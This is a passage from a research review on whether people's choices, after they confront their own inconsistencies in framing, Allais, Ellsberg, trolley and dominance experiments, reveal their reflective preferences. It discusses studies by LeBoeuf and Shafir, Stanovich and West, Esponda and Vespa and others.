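The fourth row compares students' answers when they had seen only one wording. In the disease problem, 25% of those who first saw the wording about lives saved chose the risky program, compared with 57% of those who first saw the wording about lives lost. The last row shows the gap that remains after every student has answered both wordings, and can be calculated from the two rows of inconsistent answers.

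Most students were therefore consistent, and LeBoeuf and Shafir note that Frisch had found similar proportions for the disease problem. Given the gap of 32 points, at least 32% of the students would have been cautious when the wording was about lives saved and bold when it was about lives lost if they had answered each version afresh, but only 21% were. Some students must have answered the second version differently because they had already answered the first.

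The 7% who reversed in the opposite direction chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved and the sure option when they were described as lives lost. Nobody has a theory of why a person would do this, so they were probably wavering or inattentive. Wavering should produce about as many reversals in the expected direction, and subtracting those would leave about 14% whose answers the wording had changed. In the election, the same subtraction leaves only about 5%.

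These reversals may not have depended on the 50 minutes of distraction. Researchers have usually assumed that distraction is necessary, so they have put delays and filler questions between the two versions to stop participants from noticing the repetition. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018) tested this assumption in three experiments in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*. They found framing effects within the same person without any delay or disguise, and no convincing evidence that disguising the test made it more sensitive. They did not set out to learn which answer people would settle on.

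Aczel and colleagues take the result to suggest that participants may not regard the two versions as identical, in which case the test is a poor measure of whether people are coherent. Alternatively, people might answer two questions in a row without comparing them, as they do with most questionnaires. Only a follow-up question like Frisch's can distinguish between these explanations.

Repetition alone doesn't remove the effect either. *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* (Wyszynski and Diederich, 2022) reanalyzed an experiment in which students in Bremen made 480 such choices each, with the numbers of people and the probabilities varying from trial to trial. The 43 students who passed the attention checks took the risky option in 60.1% of the loss trials and 39.9% of the gain trials. But they had only one or three seconds to answer, hardly enough to remember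 what they had chosen for the same numbers some fifty trials earlier, so they weren't looking at a conflict between their choices.

### The first wording carries over

Students in the Princeton experiment could have become consistent by working out what they thought about the disease, whatever the wording, or by remembering their first answer and repeating it. The published figures fit the second explanation better.

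The gap was 32 points among first answers, which made up half of the total, but only 14 points across all answers. The gap among second answers must therefore have been about minus 4 points, meaning that students who had just read about lives lost were slightly less likely to gamble than students who had just read about lives saved. The wording they had read 50 minutes earlier outweighed the one in front of them. For the election, the gap among second answers was similar, at about minus 5 points.

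LeBoeuf and Shafir reach the same view in a different way. They call the consistency of their more thoughtful students "an artifact of sorts", because those students were just as susceptible to the first wording as everyone else. They do not report how many of the consistent students were cautious and how many were bold. But if everyone kept their first answer, 75% of those who first saw the lives-saved wording would be consistently cautious, compared with 43% of those who first saw the lives-lost wording.

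Lawson, Larrick and colleagues (2021) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Framing, Fast and Slow*, in which 1,846 people answered both versions of twelve problems of six types. One problem describes a man who loves desserts and asks how healthy he is. One version says he gets 80% of his calories from other foods, and the other says he gets 20% from desserts. Some participants saw the two versions in sessions at least a day apart, while others saw them on the same page. The researchers also hurried some participants and slowed others down.

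People were more consistent when they saw both versions together. Slowing them down made them no more consistent than letting them take their own time, but hurrying them when both versions were on the page made them less consistent. So consistency takes some effort, and most people already make that effort without being told to.

In a separate study, the same team varied which version came first on the page. When the gain wording came first, more people took the certain option under both wordings. Lawson and colleagues conclude that people anchor on the first version they read and then make their second answer fit it, without forming a deeper view of the problem.

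This is the clearest evidence on which wording prevails, and it counts against the hope that people's reconciled choices would be better than their original ones. Neither "saved" nor "die" has an advantage of its own in these data. If the gain version always came first, people would reconcile on caution, and if the loss version always came first, more of them would reconcile on risk. Experimenters therefore have to randomize the order and report the results separately for each order.

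None of these participants faced a full confrontation, in which someone showed them two of their own answers and asked what they now wanted. Someone filling in a second answer can easily be consistent by copying the first, but someone who has already committed to two conflicting answers has to give one up, and might think harder about which. The Cornell students were in that second position with their gambles, and they did not systematically move toward the answers from any one drawing.

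### Does understanding bring acceptance?

Slovic and Tversky suggested that people's reactions to a rule of choice can be used as evidence about the rule. If the rule is sound, people who understand it better should be more willing to accept it. If they aren't, either the rule is doubtful or someone is applying it to the wrong problem. Keith Stanovich and Richard West called this idea the understanding/acceptance principle and turned it into a research program in the late 1990s.

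Stanovich and West tested the principle in two ways. One was to compare people, since the principle implies that those who score well on tests of cognitive ability, or who enjoy thinking hard, should be more likely to give the answer that a sound rule requires. In the disease problem, most participants answered both wordings alike, and that group had higher cognitive ability than those who reversed their choice. Under the principle, this result supports the standard view that the two wordings describe one decision.

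The other method, which Slovic and Tversky used on the Allais problem, was to show people arguments and see whether they changed their answers. In work published in 1999, Stanovich and West did this with two well-known probability problems. In the first, a virus infects one person in 1,000, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. A randomly chosen person tests positive, and the problem is to estimate the chance that they have the virus. Among 1,000 people there would be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the standard answer is just under 2%. In the second, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would identify 29 as blue, of which 12 would actually be blue, so the chance that the cab was blue is 12 in 29, or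 41%.

Explaining the standard answer did not produce a strong shift toward it on either problem. The comparison between people did not support the standard answer either. Participants who relied on the test result or the witness, and ignored how common the virus or the blue cabs were, had higher cognitive ability than those who gave the standard answer.

The arithmetic in both problems is sound, so it would be odd to conclude that the abler participants had refuted it. Some theorists argue that the overall share of blue cabs is not obviously relevant to this particular accident, and that it is a mistake to apply the formula mechanically. Participants who gave the standard answer may also have reached it by chance, since they did worse than others on less disputed statistics problems. The mixed results at least support the method, because a test that always favored the textbook answer would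 provide little evidence for any of those answers.

In his reply, *The understanding/acceptance principle: I understand it, but don't accept it*, Hardman (2001) doubts that the method can settle disputes between theories of rationality. He sees little evidence that anyone has applied the principle successfully. The principle cannot settle a dispute when able people are divided. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study, for example, the high scorers gave up the independence axiom about as often as they changed their choices to fit it.

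It is also unclear what abler participants do better when they see gain and loss wordings. LeBoeuf and Shafir measured how much their students enjoyed effortful thinking. In the disease problem, 79% of the half who enjoyed it more were consistent across the two wordings, compared with 65% of the other half. But the first wording they saw influenced both halves equally. LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that Stanovich and West had examined only consistency across the two versions, so they could not tell whether cognitive ability helps people resist the influence of the first.

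Another experiment in the same paper suggests that thinking harder about a single wording does little to reduce framing effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 365 students one version of each of up to seven problems, and asked half of the students to justify their choices. All seven problems produced framing effects. Of 28 tests of whether giving reasons, or enjoying thinking, changed these effects, only one was statistically significant. In that problem, a choice between surgery and radiation, the students who had to give reasons were *more* affected by the wording.

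Better thinkers seem more likely to notice when they have already answered the same question in different words. They accept that their answers should match, which supports invariance as a rule. But this doesn't support the particular answer they give, because that answer came from whichever wording they read first.

### Cancer treatments and the arithmetic of dying

Gain and loss wordings also affect medical choices, where the person choosing has more at stake. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carries a risk of dying on the operating table but gives a better chance of surviving five years. Of those who read survival figures, 75% preferred surgery, compared with 58% of those who read mortality figures.

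In 1988 McNeil and colleagues gave people a description that combined the two kinds of figures. LeBoeuf and Shafir count it among several studies that had some success in weakening framing effects this way. A combined description may be sensible for a doctor to use, but it is less useful for studying what people do with their own contradictions. People who read it make one choice with all the information in view, so they have no earlier answer to keep or abandon.

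There is also reason to think that the original problem contained a trap. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated it with 150 students in Milan, each of whom read one version, and asked them to explain their choices. Surgery attracted 81.3% with survival figures and only 20.0% with mortality figures. Students of medicine and statistics showed the effect as well. The mortality figures were:

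| Out of 100 patients | Dead during treatment | Dead by one year | Dead by five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 10 | 32 | 66 |
| Radiation | 0 | 23 | 78 |

Each death count includes the ones before it, so surgery leads to fewer deaths over five years, 66 against 78. But many students added up the counts in each row and got 108 deaths for surgery and 101 for radiation, which made radiation look safer. Some noticed that more patients seemed to have died than had been treated, suspected something was wrong, and chose radiation anyway. The survival figures don't encourage this error, because 90, then 68, then 34 people still alive must be a shrinking group.

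Macchi and Zulato then reworded the mortality version to say that 10 patients die during surgery, 22 *more* by one year and 34 *more* by five years. With this wording, the framing effect disappeared.

In this unusual case, answers to one wording deserve more trust than answers to the other. The students who added the mortality figures along the row misread them, so they were not comparing the treatments actually described. If they had seen both versions and kept their answer to the mortality figures, perhaps because they read those first, their choices would have been consistent but based on a mistake. A doctor who wanted to help them would need to find out how they had understood the numbers, as well as whether their answers matched.

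### Words that carry information

Two equivalent wordings can mean different things to a reader, most simply because the reader misreads them. A stronger objection is that people may read both correctly and still have reason to answer them differently. The framing effect would then not be an inconsistency, and people would have nothing to reconcile.

Berkeley and Humphreys raised a version of this objection about the disease problem in 1982, arguing that "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, whom somebody might still help, whereas "400 people will die" sounds final. Others have suggested that ordinary listeners hear "200" as "200 or more", since nobody can forecast an exact number. On either reading, the sure program is better in the first wording than in the second, so the popular pair of answers makes sense.

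Stanovich and West reply that if this were the natural reading, more able participants should adopt it at least as often as others, but they were more likely to treat the versions as equivalent. This is decent evidence about what the words convey to careful readers, but it isn't conclusive, because people who do well on tests are also practiced at guessing what a question is supposed to mean. An experimenter could settle this for each participant by asking how many people they expect to die under each program. If a participant's numbers differ between the versions, their two answers don't conflict.

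In 2006, Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued more generally that two logically equivalent descriptions can carry different information, because a speaker's choice between them is itself a clue. Their standard example is a glass with water up to the middle. People tend to call it half full if it used to be empty and half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can infer, with some reliability, that it once held more water. Similarly, a doctor who says that 80% of patients survive a treatment probably thinks it is a good one. A patient who is more willing to accept it after hearing this than after hearing that 20% die may be responding to the doctor's apparent opinion, which is sensible.

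Sher and McKenzie's argument is plausible for separate groups that each hear one description. It works less well when the same person hears both descriptions from the same source. A doctor who says both that 80% survive and that 20% die has given no hint either way. In a confrontation, the participant can also see that the experimenter wrote both versions and that neither expresses a recommendation. Anyone who had relied on such a hint now has a reason to withdraw at least one answer. So the argument can excuse the original reversal without excusing a person who keeps it after seeing both versions.

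The clue may still mislead the patient after it has stopped being informative. If the first wording suggested that the treatment was good, and the patient formed an opinion on that basis, the opinion can remain even when the suggestion no longer holds. This could be one explanation for Lawson and colleagues' finding that the second answer follows the first.

### Descriptions that bring out different reasons

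In *Frame It Again* (2020), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that a person can know that two descriptions refer to the same act, understand both fully, and still reasonably value the act differently under each. His best-known example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's tragedy, who can sail for Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. The sacrifice seems better to him than abandoning the expedition when it is described as obeying the goddess Artemis, but worse when it is described as murdering his daughter. Each description highlights a genuine reason that the other leaves in the background.

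A defender of invariance can accept all of this and still object to the conclusion. If Agamemnon kills his daughter, the act will be both obedience and murder, whichever he has in mind. Once he sees both reasons, he can weigh them together and make a decision about that single act. On this view, the two descriptions help him collect reasons, and they should have no influence after that. Bermúdez would answer that some reasons can't be weighed on a common scale, so a person may see both and remain torn. That seems right about hard choices, but someone who is torn has not yet formed a preference, which is different from having two.

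The argument also covers fewer cases than it first appears to. Obedience and murder are different considerations, whereas 200 people saved and 400 people dead are the same consideration worded differently. Bermúdez himself defends only some framing effects as rational. LeBoeuf and Shafir's election example falls between these cases. They concede that it isn't purely a rewording, since a voter may have a real reason to care which candidate represents the status quo.

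The distinction matters in politics, where some people see framing effects as evidence that citizens are incompetent (Druckman, 2001). A citizen who changes position when one wording stresses a policy's cost and another its fairness might be learning that the policy has two sides. The charge of incompetence is easier to sustain when both wordings describe the same outcomes, as the "saved" and "die" versions do. Even there, 72% of the Princeton students gave matching answers once they had seen both versions. A critic should worry more that the side that speaks first may decide what those matching answers are.

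### Moral dilemmas

With moral dilemmas, people disagree about whether the two cases are equivalent. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge problem, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man. These judgments are inconsistent if only the number of lives matters, since acting kills one person and saves five in both cases, but they are consistent if it is worse to use a person's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect.

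In a 2018 study, Netta Barak-Corren and three colleagues had people judge the two dilemmas at the same time. The participants' judgments became more consistent, and the distinction between intended and incidental harm, which usually explains why people judge the cases differently, influenced them less.

To say that the participants had seen through an illusion is to assume that only the number of lives matters. Showing two cases side by side makes their common features easy to see, and the most obvious one here is the numbers. It may also make people feel that they are supposed to treat the cases alike. People can become consistent either by approving of the push or by condemning the diversion. These judgments imply opposite actions, so a rise in consistency is no more informative here than it was for the Allais problem.

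The order of the cases matters here too. People who first condemn pushing the man tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly afterwards. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked whether professional philosophers show the same effect. Philosophers should be the most likely to have a considered opinion about trolley cases, since many have taught the problem for years.

In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, philosophers showed substantial order effects in the trolley cases and substantial framing effects in a version of the disease problem. They were no less susceptible than academics from other fields. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or that they had held a stable opinion before the experiment, did no better. The researchers also made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about variants of the scenario and other ways of describing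 it, but this did not reduce the effects.

Instructing people to imagine other descriptions comes close to asking them to confront their own inconsistency. The instruction's failure suggests that people don't readily think of the other wording, or that they do but it influences them less than the wording they read. The study rules out the idea that expertise gives people an answer of their own that the wording can't change. It doesn't show that the philosophers would have defended conflicting answers to the disease problem, since they never saw a pair of their own, and many would presumably have been embarrassed to see one.

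In all these cases, people adjust one particular judgment to fit another. In two experiments published in 2015 as *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel tested what happens when a judgment conflicts with a general principle. Their participants strongly endorsed the utilitarian principle that one should do whatever saves the most lives. They then considered a dilemma in which acting on the principle would be so repugnant that an overwhelming majority rejected it. The classic example of such a dilemma is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. Afterwards participants endorsed the principle less, and the change was still there several hours later.

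These participants lowered their rating of the principle after seeing a single case, without anyone arguing with them. At Ohio State, by contrast, people changed their lottery choices far more often than they dropped the axiom. The measures differ, since lowering a rating is easier than renouncing a rule, but the opposite results make sense. Almost everyone is sure that the surgeon must not kill the visitor, whereas most people don't feel strongly about whether a 20% chance of $10 is better than a 40% chance of $6, so they can easily give up either choice.

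Some of Horne and colleagues' participants may never have believed the principle as it was worded. A person who agrees that one should save the most lives is probably thinking of rescues and ambulances, and hadn't considered what the principle implies in the surgeon case. They would then be lowering their rating to correct for the wording, without changing their moral views. The same could be true of people who pick an axiom from a diagram and drop it when they see what it requires.

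## Second chances without an argument

Some of the people who became consistent after a confrontation would have done so without one, because more time, practice or hearing the question again can also change an answer. Placebo revisions measure this only in part, because people whose answers already match are probably surer of them. A better comparison would be with people whose answers conflict and who get to choose again without anyone pointing out the conflict.

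### Asking again

People often change an answer for no visible reason. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, participants repeated a choice between options they had found almost equally good, and only 70.8% of their second answers matched the originals. Reversal rates of up to a third are common in such studies.

Changing just one of the two answers to an Allais problem removes the violation, so a lot of correction could come from wavering alone. If each answer independently has a 29% chance of changing when the problem is repeated, a person will change exactly one of them 2 × 0.29 × 0.71 = 41% of the time. That is probably too high for a typical problem, because most choices are less finely balanced than these.

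Breig and Feldman designed an experiment on unprompted revision in *Pre-Analysis Plan for Risky Mistakes and Revisions* (2019) and published it as *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions* (2024). They call a decision a mistake if the person would later revise it when offered the chance. This definition is broader than the one in this report because the decision need not break any axiom.

In each problem, participants moved a slider to trade a bigger prize against a better chance of winning it. They went through 25 problems twice, then could revise 36 of their 50 choices. For half of the revision problems, the screen showed what they had chosen before. Breig and Feldman also varied whether participants revised one answer at a time or both answers to the same problem together.

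In a pilot with 33 people, reminding them of their earlier answers reduced the chance of a revision by 24 percentage points. Part of the reduction arose because people who have forgotten where they left a slider rarely put it back in exactly the same place. People in a confrontation can see their old answers, so they should change fewer of them by accident than people who answer afresh. Revising both answers together made almost no difference, with or without the reminder. The pilot therefore gave no sign that seeing two of their own answers to one question made people more willing to revise, though 33 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

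The pilot also suggests that a second look improves people's choices by removing a little noise, even when nobody tells them what to look for. Breig and Feldman estimated each person's attitude to risk, then calculated how much of the highest possible utility their choices achieved. Revising raised this share by 2.3 percentage points when they estimated the attitude from the revised choices, and by 1.0 point when they used the original choices. The smaller figure is more convincing, because revised choices will naturally score well by a standard derived from them.

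Tests with an answer key show the same thing more directly. In the multiple-choice experiment reported in *Beyond the Bubble*, participants changed their answer at least once on 17.5% of questions. Of the final changes, 55.5% went from wrong to right and 23.4% from right to wrong, while the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. The changes helped on balance, but almost half did not produce a correct answer. Lottery choices usually have no answer key, so an experimenter who counts only the moves toward consistency can't tell which are improvements.

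### Practice with and without results

With practice, people may learn by thought, as they face similar problems repeatedly and work out what they want, or by feedback, as they see what their choices lead to. *Data Van de Kuilen & Wakker (2006)* lists every choice from an experiment that separated these two kinds of learning. The 52 participants went through 15 rounds of common-ratio problems, and only half of them received feedback on their choices.

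The table counts the pairs of choices in the first five and last five rounds. Each column covers 26 people and 130 pairs.

| | Feedback, rounds 1–5 | Feedback, rounds 11–15 | No feedback, rounds 1–5 | No feedback, rounds 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer option both times | 25 | 30 | 21 | 18 |
| Riskier option both times | 44 | 63 | 27 | 25 |
| Allais pattern | 37 | 26 | 53 | 56 |
| Opposite pattern | 24 | 11 | 29 | 31 |
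| Total violations | 61 (47%) | 37 (28%) | 82 (63%) | 87 (67%) |

Violations fell by well over a third among people who got feedback and did not fall at all among those who didn't. The groups already differed in the first round, when 12 of 26 people with feedback broke the axiom, compared with 18 of 26 without, so the change within each group is more informative than the gap between them at the end.

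Thinking by itself affected some people, though not in the way Savage would have predicted. By the last five rounds, 7 of the 26 participants without feedback had settled into repeating the same kind of violation every time, five in Allais's direction and two in the opposite direction. Nobody with feedback did this. The seven may have worked out what they wanted, or they may have found a routine to get through a tedious session, much as fatigue may have led the Ohio State students to leave conflicts unresolved.

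Feedback moved people mainly toward the riskier option. Pairs with the riskier option both times rose by 19, while pairs with the safer option both times rose by only 5. Experience may have corrected an exaggerated fear of losing. But playing many rounds and watching the results may also lead people to think about average winnings, which is sensible for a long series of gambles but not necessarily for a single one. The shift after fifteen rounds of practice therefore doesn't show that a cautious choice in a one-off gamble was wrong.

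The same difference between thought and feedback appears in *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis*, an experiment with 62 participants. The economist Charles Plott's hypothesis is that people have coherent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to discover them. Expected utility theory requires people to weigh probabilities in proportion to their size, but they usually don't. Participants' weighting moved significantly closer to proportional when they received feedback after each choice, but not when they received none.

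However, people can choose consistently and still be averse to risk. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people made 75 choices from 15 sets of lotteries. The choices of a minority, 53 participants, fitted expected utility theory, and 52 of them were averse to risk. More than half of the participants violated transitivity, even when the analysis allowed for indifference, so that picking different lotteries from the same set did not necessarily count as an error.

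Van de Kuilen and Wakker's data also show how often a violation disappears when people simply play another round, a figure the confrontation studies lack. Without feedback, people who had broken the axiom in one round obeyed it in the next round in 31% of cases (73 of 235), while those who had obeyed it broke it in the next round in 55% of cases (71 of 129).

The first of these rates is close to the rates at which Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their lotteries to fit independence, which were 34% at Ohio State and 31% online. Confrontation may still have had an effect there. Van de Kuilen and Wakker's participants chose afresh each round, whereas people in a confrontation see their earlier answers, and Breig and Feldman's pilot suggests that seeing them makes people more likely to keep them. The right base rate is therefore probably below 31%. But nobody has measured it for those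 lotteries, so we can only guess what share of the corrections was due to the axiom itself.

### Twenty seconds to reconsider

In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) studied how people revise their choices within a single problem, rather than over many problems as with practice. Participants had a budget to buy a fixed amount of gasoline and kept whatever they didn't spend. Each offer showed a quantity and a price but not the price per liter, so finding the cheapest took some effort. Participants had an incentive to make a first choice quickly, and could then revise it for about 20 seconds.

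Gaudeul and Crosetto studied the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes the option it resembles more popular, as the white lottery could do for the black one at Ohio State. Their inferior option was a third offer, plainly worse than one of the two main offers but not the other.

The effect was strong in the first few seconds and then declined in both experiments, one with 111 people, mostly students, and the other with 198 people from the general population. It fell to zero in one experiment and to about a third of its peak in the other. Part of the decline came from people changing their minds without being told that their choices were inconsistent. Another part came from slower participants, who made their first choice later and were less susceptible from the start.

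These revisions were corrections, since one offer was cheaper and people moved toward it. But when the two main offers had the same price per liter, the effect stayed large. More time helps people find a better answer if there is one, but it doesn't remove an arbitrary influence on a choice between equally good options. In many lottery problems in confrontation studies, the options are nearly equally good.

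Waiting can also change choices that have no right answer. Gaudeul and Crosetto cite experiments in which a compulsory wait made people less impatient with money and led them to choose healthier food. Most observers would welcome those changes, but they don't show that the impatient choice was wrong for the person who made it.

### Imagining the event that matters

Savage changed his mind by imagining that one of the tickets that mattered had come up. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2023) tested the effect of asking the question that way from the start. They ran five problems with 1,164 participants: the Ellsberg problem, the two kinds of Allais problem, an auction and an election.

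In their version of Ellsberg's urn, the 60 balls that are not red are yellow or blue. The standard wording offers two bets, "red or blue" and "yellow or blue", so a blue ball wins $10 either way. The contingent wording tells people that they will get $10 if the ball is blue, and asks which color they want to bet on if it is not. People answer before anyone draws a ball, so both wordings describe the same decision.

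The comparison splits the sure-thing principle into two requirements. The first is that people should choose in the whole problem as they would if they knew that the event that matters had happened. Esponda and Vespa use the name "sure-thing principle" only for this requirement. The second is that the choice people would make with that knowledge should not depend on the shared payoff in the irrelevant event. Someone can break the full principle by failing either requirement, but only failing the second reflects a view about the shared payoff.

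Between 20% and 70% of people failed the first requirement, depending on the problem. With the contingent wording, violations fell by half in four of the five problems. These were violations of dominance in the auction and election, and of the full principle in the other problems. In the common-ratio problem, the wording hardly changed how many people chose each option, but it made people's two answers agree more often.

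The original Allais problem was the exception. The contingent wording made some people consistent and about as many others inconsistent, as the arguments did in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment. Esponda and Vespa showed the payoffs event by event in both wordings, which already keeps this kind of violation fairly rare, so the contingent wording had fewer to remove. Even so, the problem that started the dispute gives the least support to the idea that violations come from failing to think through the events.

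Esponda and Vespa then tried a milder wording for the Ellsberg and election problems. It pointed out that the choice could affect the payoff only in certain events, but it didn't ask people to imagine being in them. This produced no statistically significant drop in violations. People could see which events mattered and still not reason as if they were in them. A ticket table like Savage's also shows which events matter, so displaying one may not get participants to take the step that changed Savage's mind.

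The contingent answers aren't necessarily what people would want if they thought clearly. Esponda and Vespa's participants did not see their two answers together and say which they preferred. Asking people to suppose that the ball isn't blue also draws attention away from the known 60-in-90 chance that "yellow or blue" wins, and those who care about known odds could reasonably object to that. Esponda and Vespa lean toward treating the contingent answers as what people would want. They argue that people are unable, rather than unwilling, to do the imagining, though they concede that the matter isn't fully settled.

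### A worse gamble that survives training

The case for a clearer view ought to be strongest when one option is better on every ticket. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, used these two gambles:

- Better gamble: a 5% chance of £12, a 5% chance of £14 and a 90% chance of £96.
- Worse gamble: a 10% chance of £12, a 5% chance of £90 and an 85% chance of £96.

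The worse gamble seems attractive because two of its three prizes are large. Laying out the same gambles as 20 tickets removes the attraction:

| | 1 ticket | 1 ticket | 1 ticket | 17 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better gamble | £12 | £14 | £96 | £96 |
| Worse gamble | £12 | £12 | £90 | £96 |

After exclusions, the first experiment had 1,072 online participants. Of those who saw the three-prize version, 68% chose the worse gamble, compared with 18% of a group that saw the ticket version. Evidently most people want more money and can tell which gamble offers it when the tickets are lined up.

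Two other groups, with 687 people in all, chose in the three-prize version, went through training and then chose in that version again. In training, they switched between the two versions at least six times, while lines on the screen showed how each prize divided into tickets. They were told to compare the gambles ticket by ticket and find the one that always paid at least as much. One group trained on a similar pair of gambles with different prizes, to test whether the lesson would carry over, and the results were much the same.

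After this, 166 people switched from the worse gamble to the better one, and 92 switched from the better to the worse. The share choosing the worse gamble fell by 11 percentage points but was still about 59%. The published rates imply that roughly 35% of those who began with the worse gamble switched, as did roughly 44% of those who began with the better one. Reported alone, the 35% figure would seem to show that the lesson had worked.

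Even the 11 points may overstate the effect of training. The first experiment had no group that chose twice without training, and the same researchers had earlier found that violations decline with repetition alone. They added an untrained group in a second experiment and concluded from both experiments that training reduced violations only minimally. People who switched views more often than required violated dominance less, but they may have been more attentive from the start.

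Carelessness doesn't explain why the ticket version produced so few errors, though some participants were surely careless, and most had little at stake because the experimenters paid only a selected participant. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to stop treating a gamble as separate branches, each with a prize and a chance, and may even resist stopping. If so, people could learn that two displays are equivalent and still not see the equivalence when only one is on the screen.

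So people who keep a choice after an explanation have not necessarily considered and rejected the explanation. Here most people kept a choice that pays the same or less on every ticket, and few of them would probably defend it. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the 17 people who repeated the Allais pattern in Osnabrück.

### Three ways to find a choice worth improving

Since neither changing an answer nor keeping it proves much, researchers have looked for other signs that a choice was poor. Bernheim and colleagues compared three of them in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They focused on avoiding risk even when little money is at stake and on the Allais pattern in common-ratio problems. They define a choice as improvable if a planner who had the person's information and goals, and could always find the best option, would choose differently.

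*Characterization assessment* checks whether people understood the options and their consequences, and discounts choices based on a misunderstanding. It gave no reason to treat either pattern as improvable.

*Decision confidence* asks people how sure they are that they chose well, and treats low confidence as a sign of a possible mistake. By this test, the likelier mistakes were the choices that did *not* show the two patterns.

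*Pattern matching* gives people tasks that resemble lotteries but involve no risk, so that there is a correct answer, and checks whether their choices follow the same patterns as in the lotteries. The same patterns appeared, which by this test suggests they are errors in the lotteries too.

Bernheim and colleagues then examined why the methods disagreed. The understanding checks missed a substantial share of the bad choices in the riskless tasks, where the experimenters knew the right answer, so the checks probably miss some in lotteries too. Low confidence often meant only that a person was nervous about the outcome, nearly indifferent or unsure what they ought to value. As for pattern matching, many people had mistaken the riskless tasks for risky ones. Among those who hadn't, both patterns were much weaker, and what remained wasn't evidence of errors in the lottery choices.

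This disagreement affects how to interpret revisions. Suppose someone shows the Allais pattern in a common-ratio problem, then chooses consistently when given a second chance. On the pattern-matching view, they have corrected an error. Going by confidence, they have moved to the kind of answer that people tend to trust less. And if they understood both gambles all along, there was no misunderstanding to correct. The revision alone is consistent with all three readings.

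Changing an answer is better evidence that someone corrected a mistake when the experimenter can identify the mistake. The Milan students who added up the deaths from surgery had misread a table, and the gasoline buyers had overlooked a cheaper offer. In most of the lottery experiments nobody has found a comparable misunderstanding, so the main evidence that people had made a mistake is that they changed their answers.

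## Whether the reconciled answer is a reflective preference

A person's reflective preference is what they would prefer after full and careful thought, free of errors of reasoning. Nobody can observe one directly, so an adviser or a government that wants to act on it needs a stand-in. A reconciled choice looks like a better stand-in than the conflicting answers it replaces. Where no plain misunderstanding lay behind the original choices, as in most of the lottery experiments, the case for using it depends on a more general argument:

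- After a confrontation, people know more about their own choices, because they have seen that two of them conflict.
- Choices that people make with more information and fewer errors are closer to what they would want after full thought.
- The reconciled choice is therefore better evidence of what they want than their original choices were.

Nielsen and Rehbeck take the revised answers to be closer to the preferences people want to express, because people who saw a rule they had picked next to the choices that broke it had strictly more information than when they made either decision. They also conclude that if someone wants to obey independence but doesn't manage it, a policymaker might make that person better off by giving them something they would not have chosen.

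Benjamin and colleagues rely more on philosophy. Several accounts of well-being appeal to what a person would want under ideal conditions. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, what is good for someone is what they would want for their actual self if they had full and vivid knowledge of their situation and reasoned without error. In welfare economics, Douglas Bernheim similarly argues that choices deserve deference when people make them under conditions that help them process information well. Benjamin and colleagues admit that a laboratory session can't provide ideal conditions, so they also assume that a choice is a better guide when conditions are closer to the ideal.

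### Gilboa's test

Gilboa's test counts behavior as rational for a person who doesn't wish to change it after seeing it analyzed, and it doesn't require ideal conditions. Gilboa proposed it while asking what decision theorists should do after experiments had shown people breaking every classical axiom. They could change the theory to fit people, or they could "preach" the theory to them. If people are convinced and want to change their choices, the theory has succeeded as a guide, and helping people follow it helps them by their own standards. Nielsen and Rehbeck think their results support preaching, at least for many people.

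The only standard in this test is the person's own. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* points out that this makes rationality subjective, so the Allais pattern can be rational for one person and irrational for another. This suits experiments in which some people give up the pattern and others keep it.

But whether a choice counts as rational under this test depends on the explanation and on whether the person understood it. Someone who didn't follow the explanation has no wish to change their choice, so it passes. After training, most people still chose a gamble that paid the same or less than the alternative on every ticket, and it would be odd to call that choice rational for them.

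People can also keep a choice for a reason the explanation never addressed. In the Ellsberg problem, most people prefer to bet on colors whose share of the urn they know. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, reports that 80% of Slovic and Tversky's participants still did so after reading advice about the problem. Chen suspected that they were avoiding a bet against whoever filled the urn, who knows what is in it, rather than avoiding unknown odds. Refusing to bet against someone better informed is sensible in ordinary life. When other participants filled the urn, which removed the experimenter's advantage, people preferred the bet with unknown odds.

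Other experiments Chen describes have mixed results. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker also found no aversion to unknown odds when fellow participants filled the urn. Oechssler and Roomets filled their urn by letting balls bounce down an irregular board of nails, and most of their participants still avoided the unknown odds. If Chen is right, the people who kept their choices may have had a good reason, but it was not a liking for known odds, so an adviser who always steered them toward known odds would have misunderstood them.

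A wish to change shows that someone is dissatisfied with their old choices, but it doesn't show that they would be satisfied with the new ones after the same scrutiny. Someone persuaded by Savage's argument might change back after hearing Allais's.

### Two ways to repair the Allais pattern

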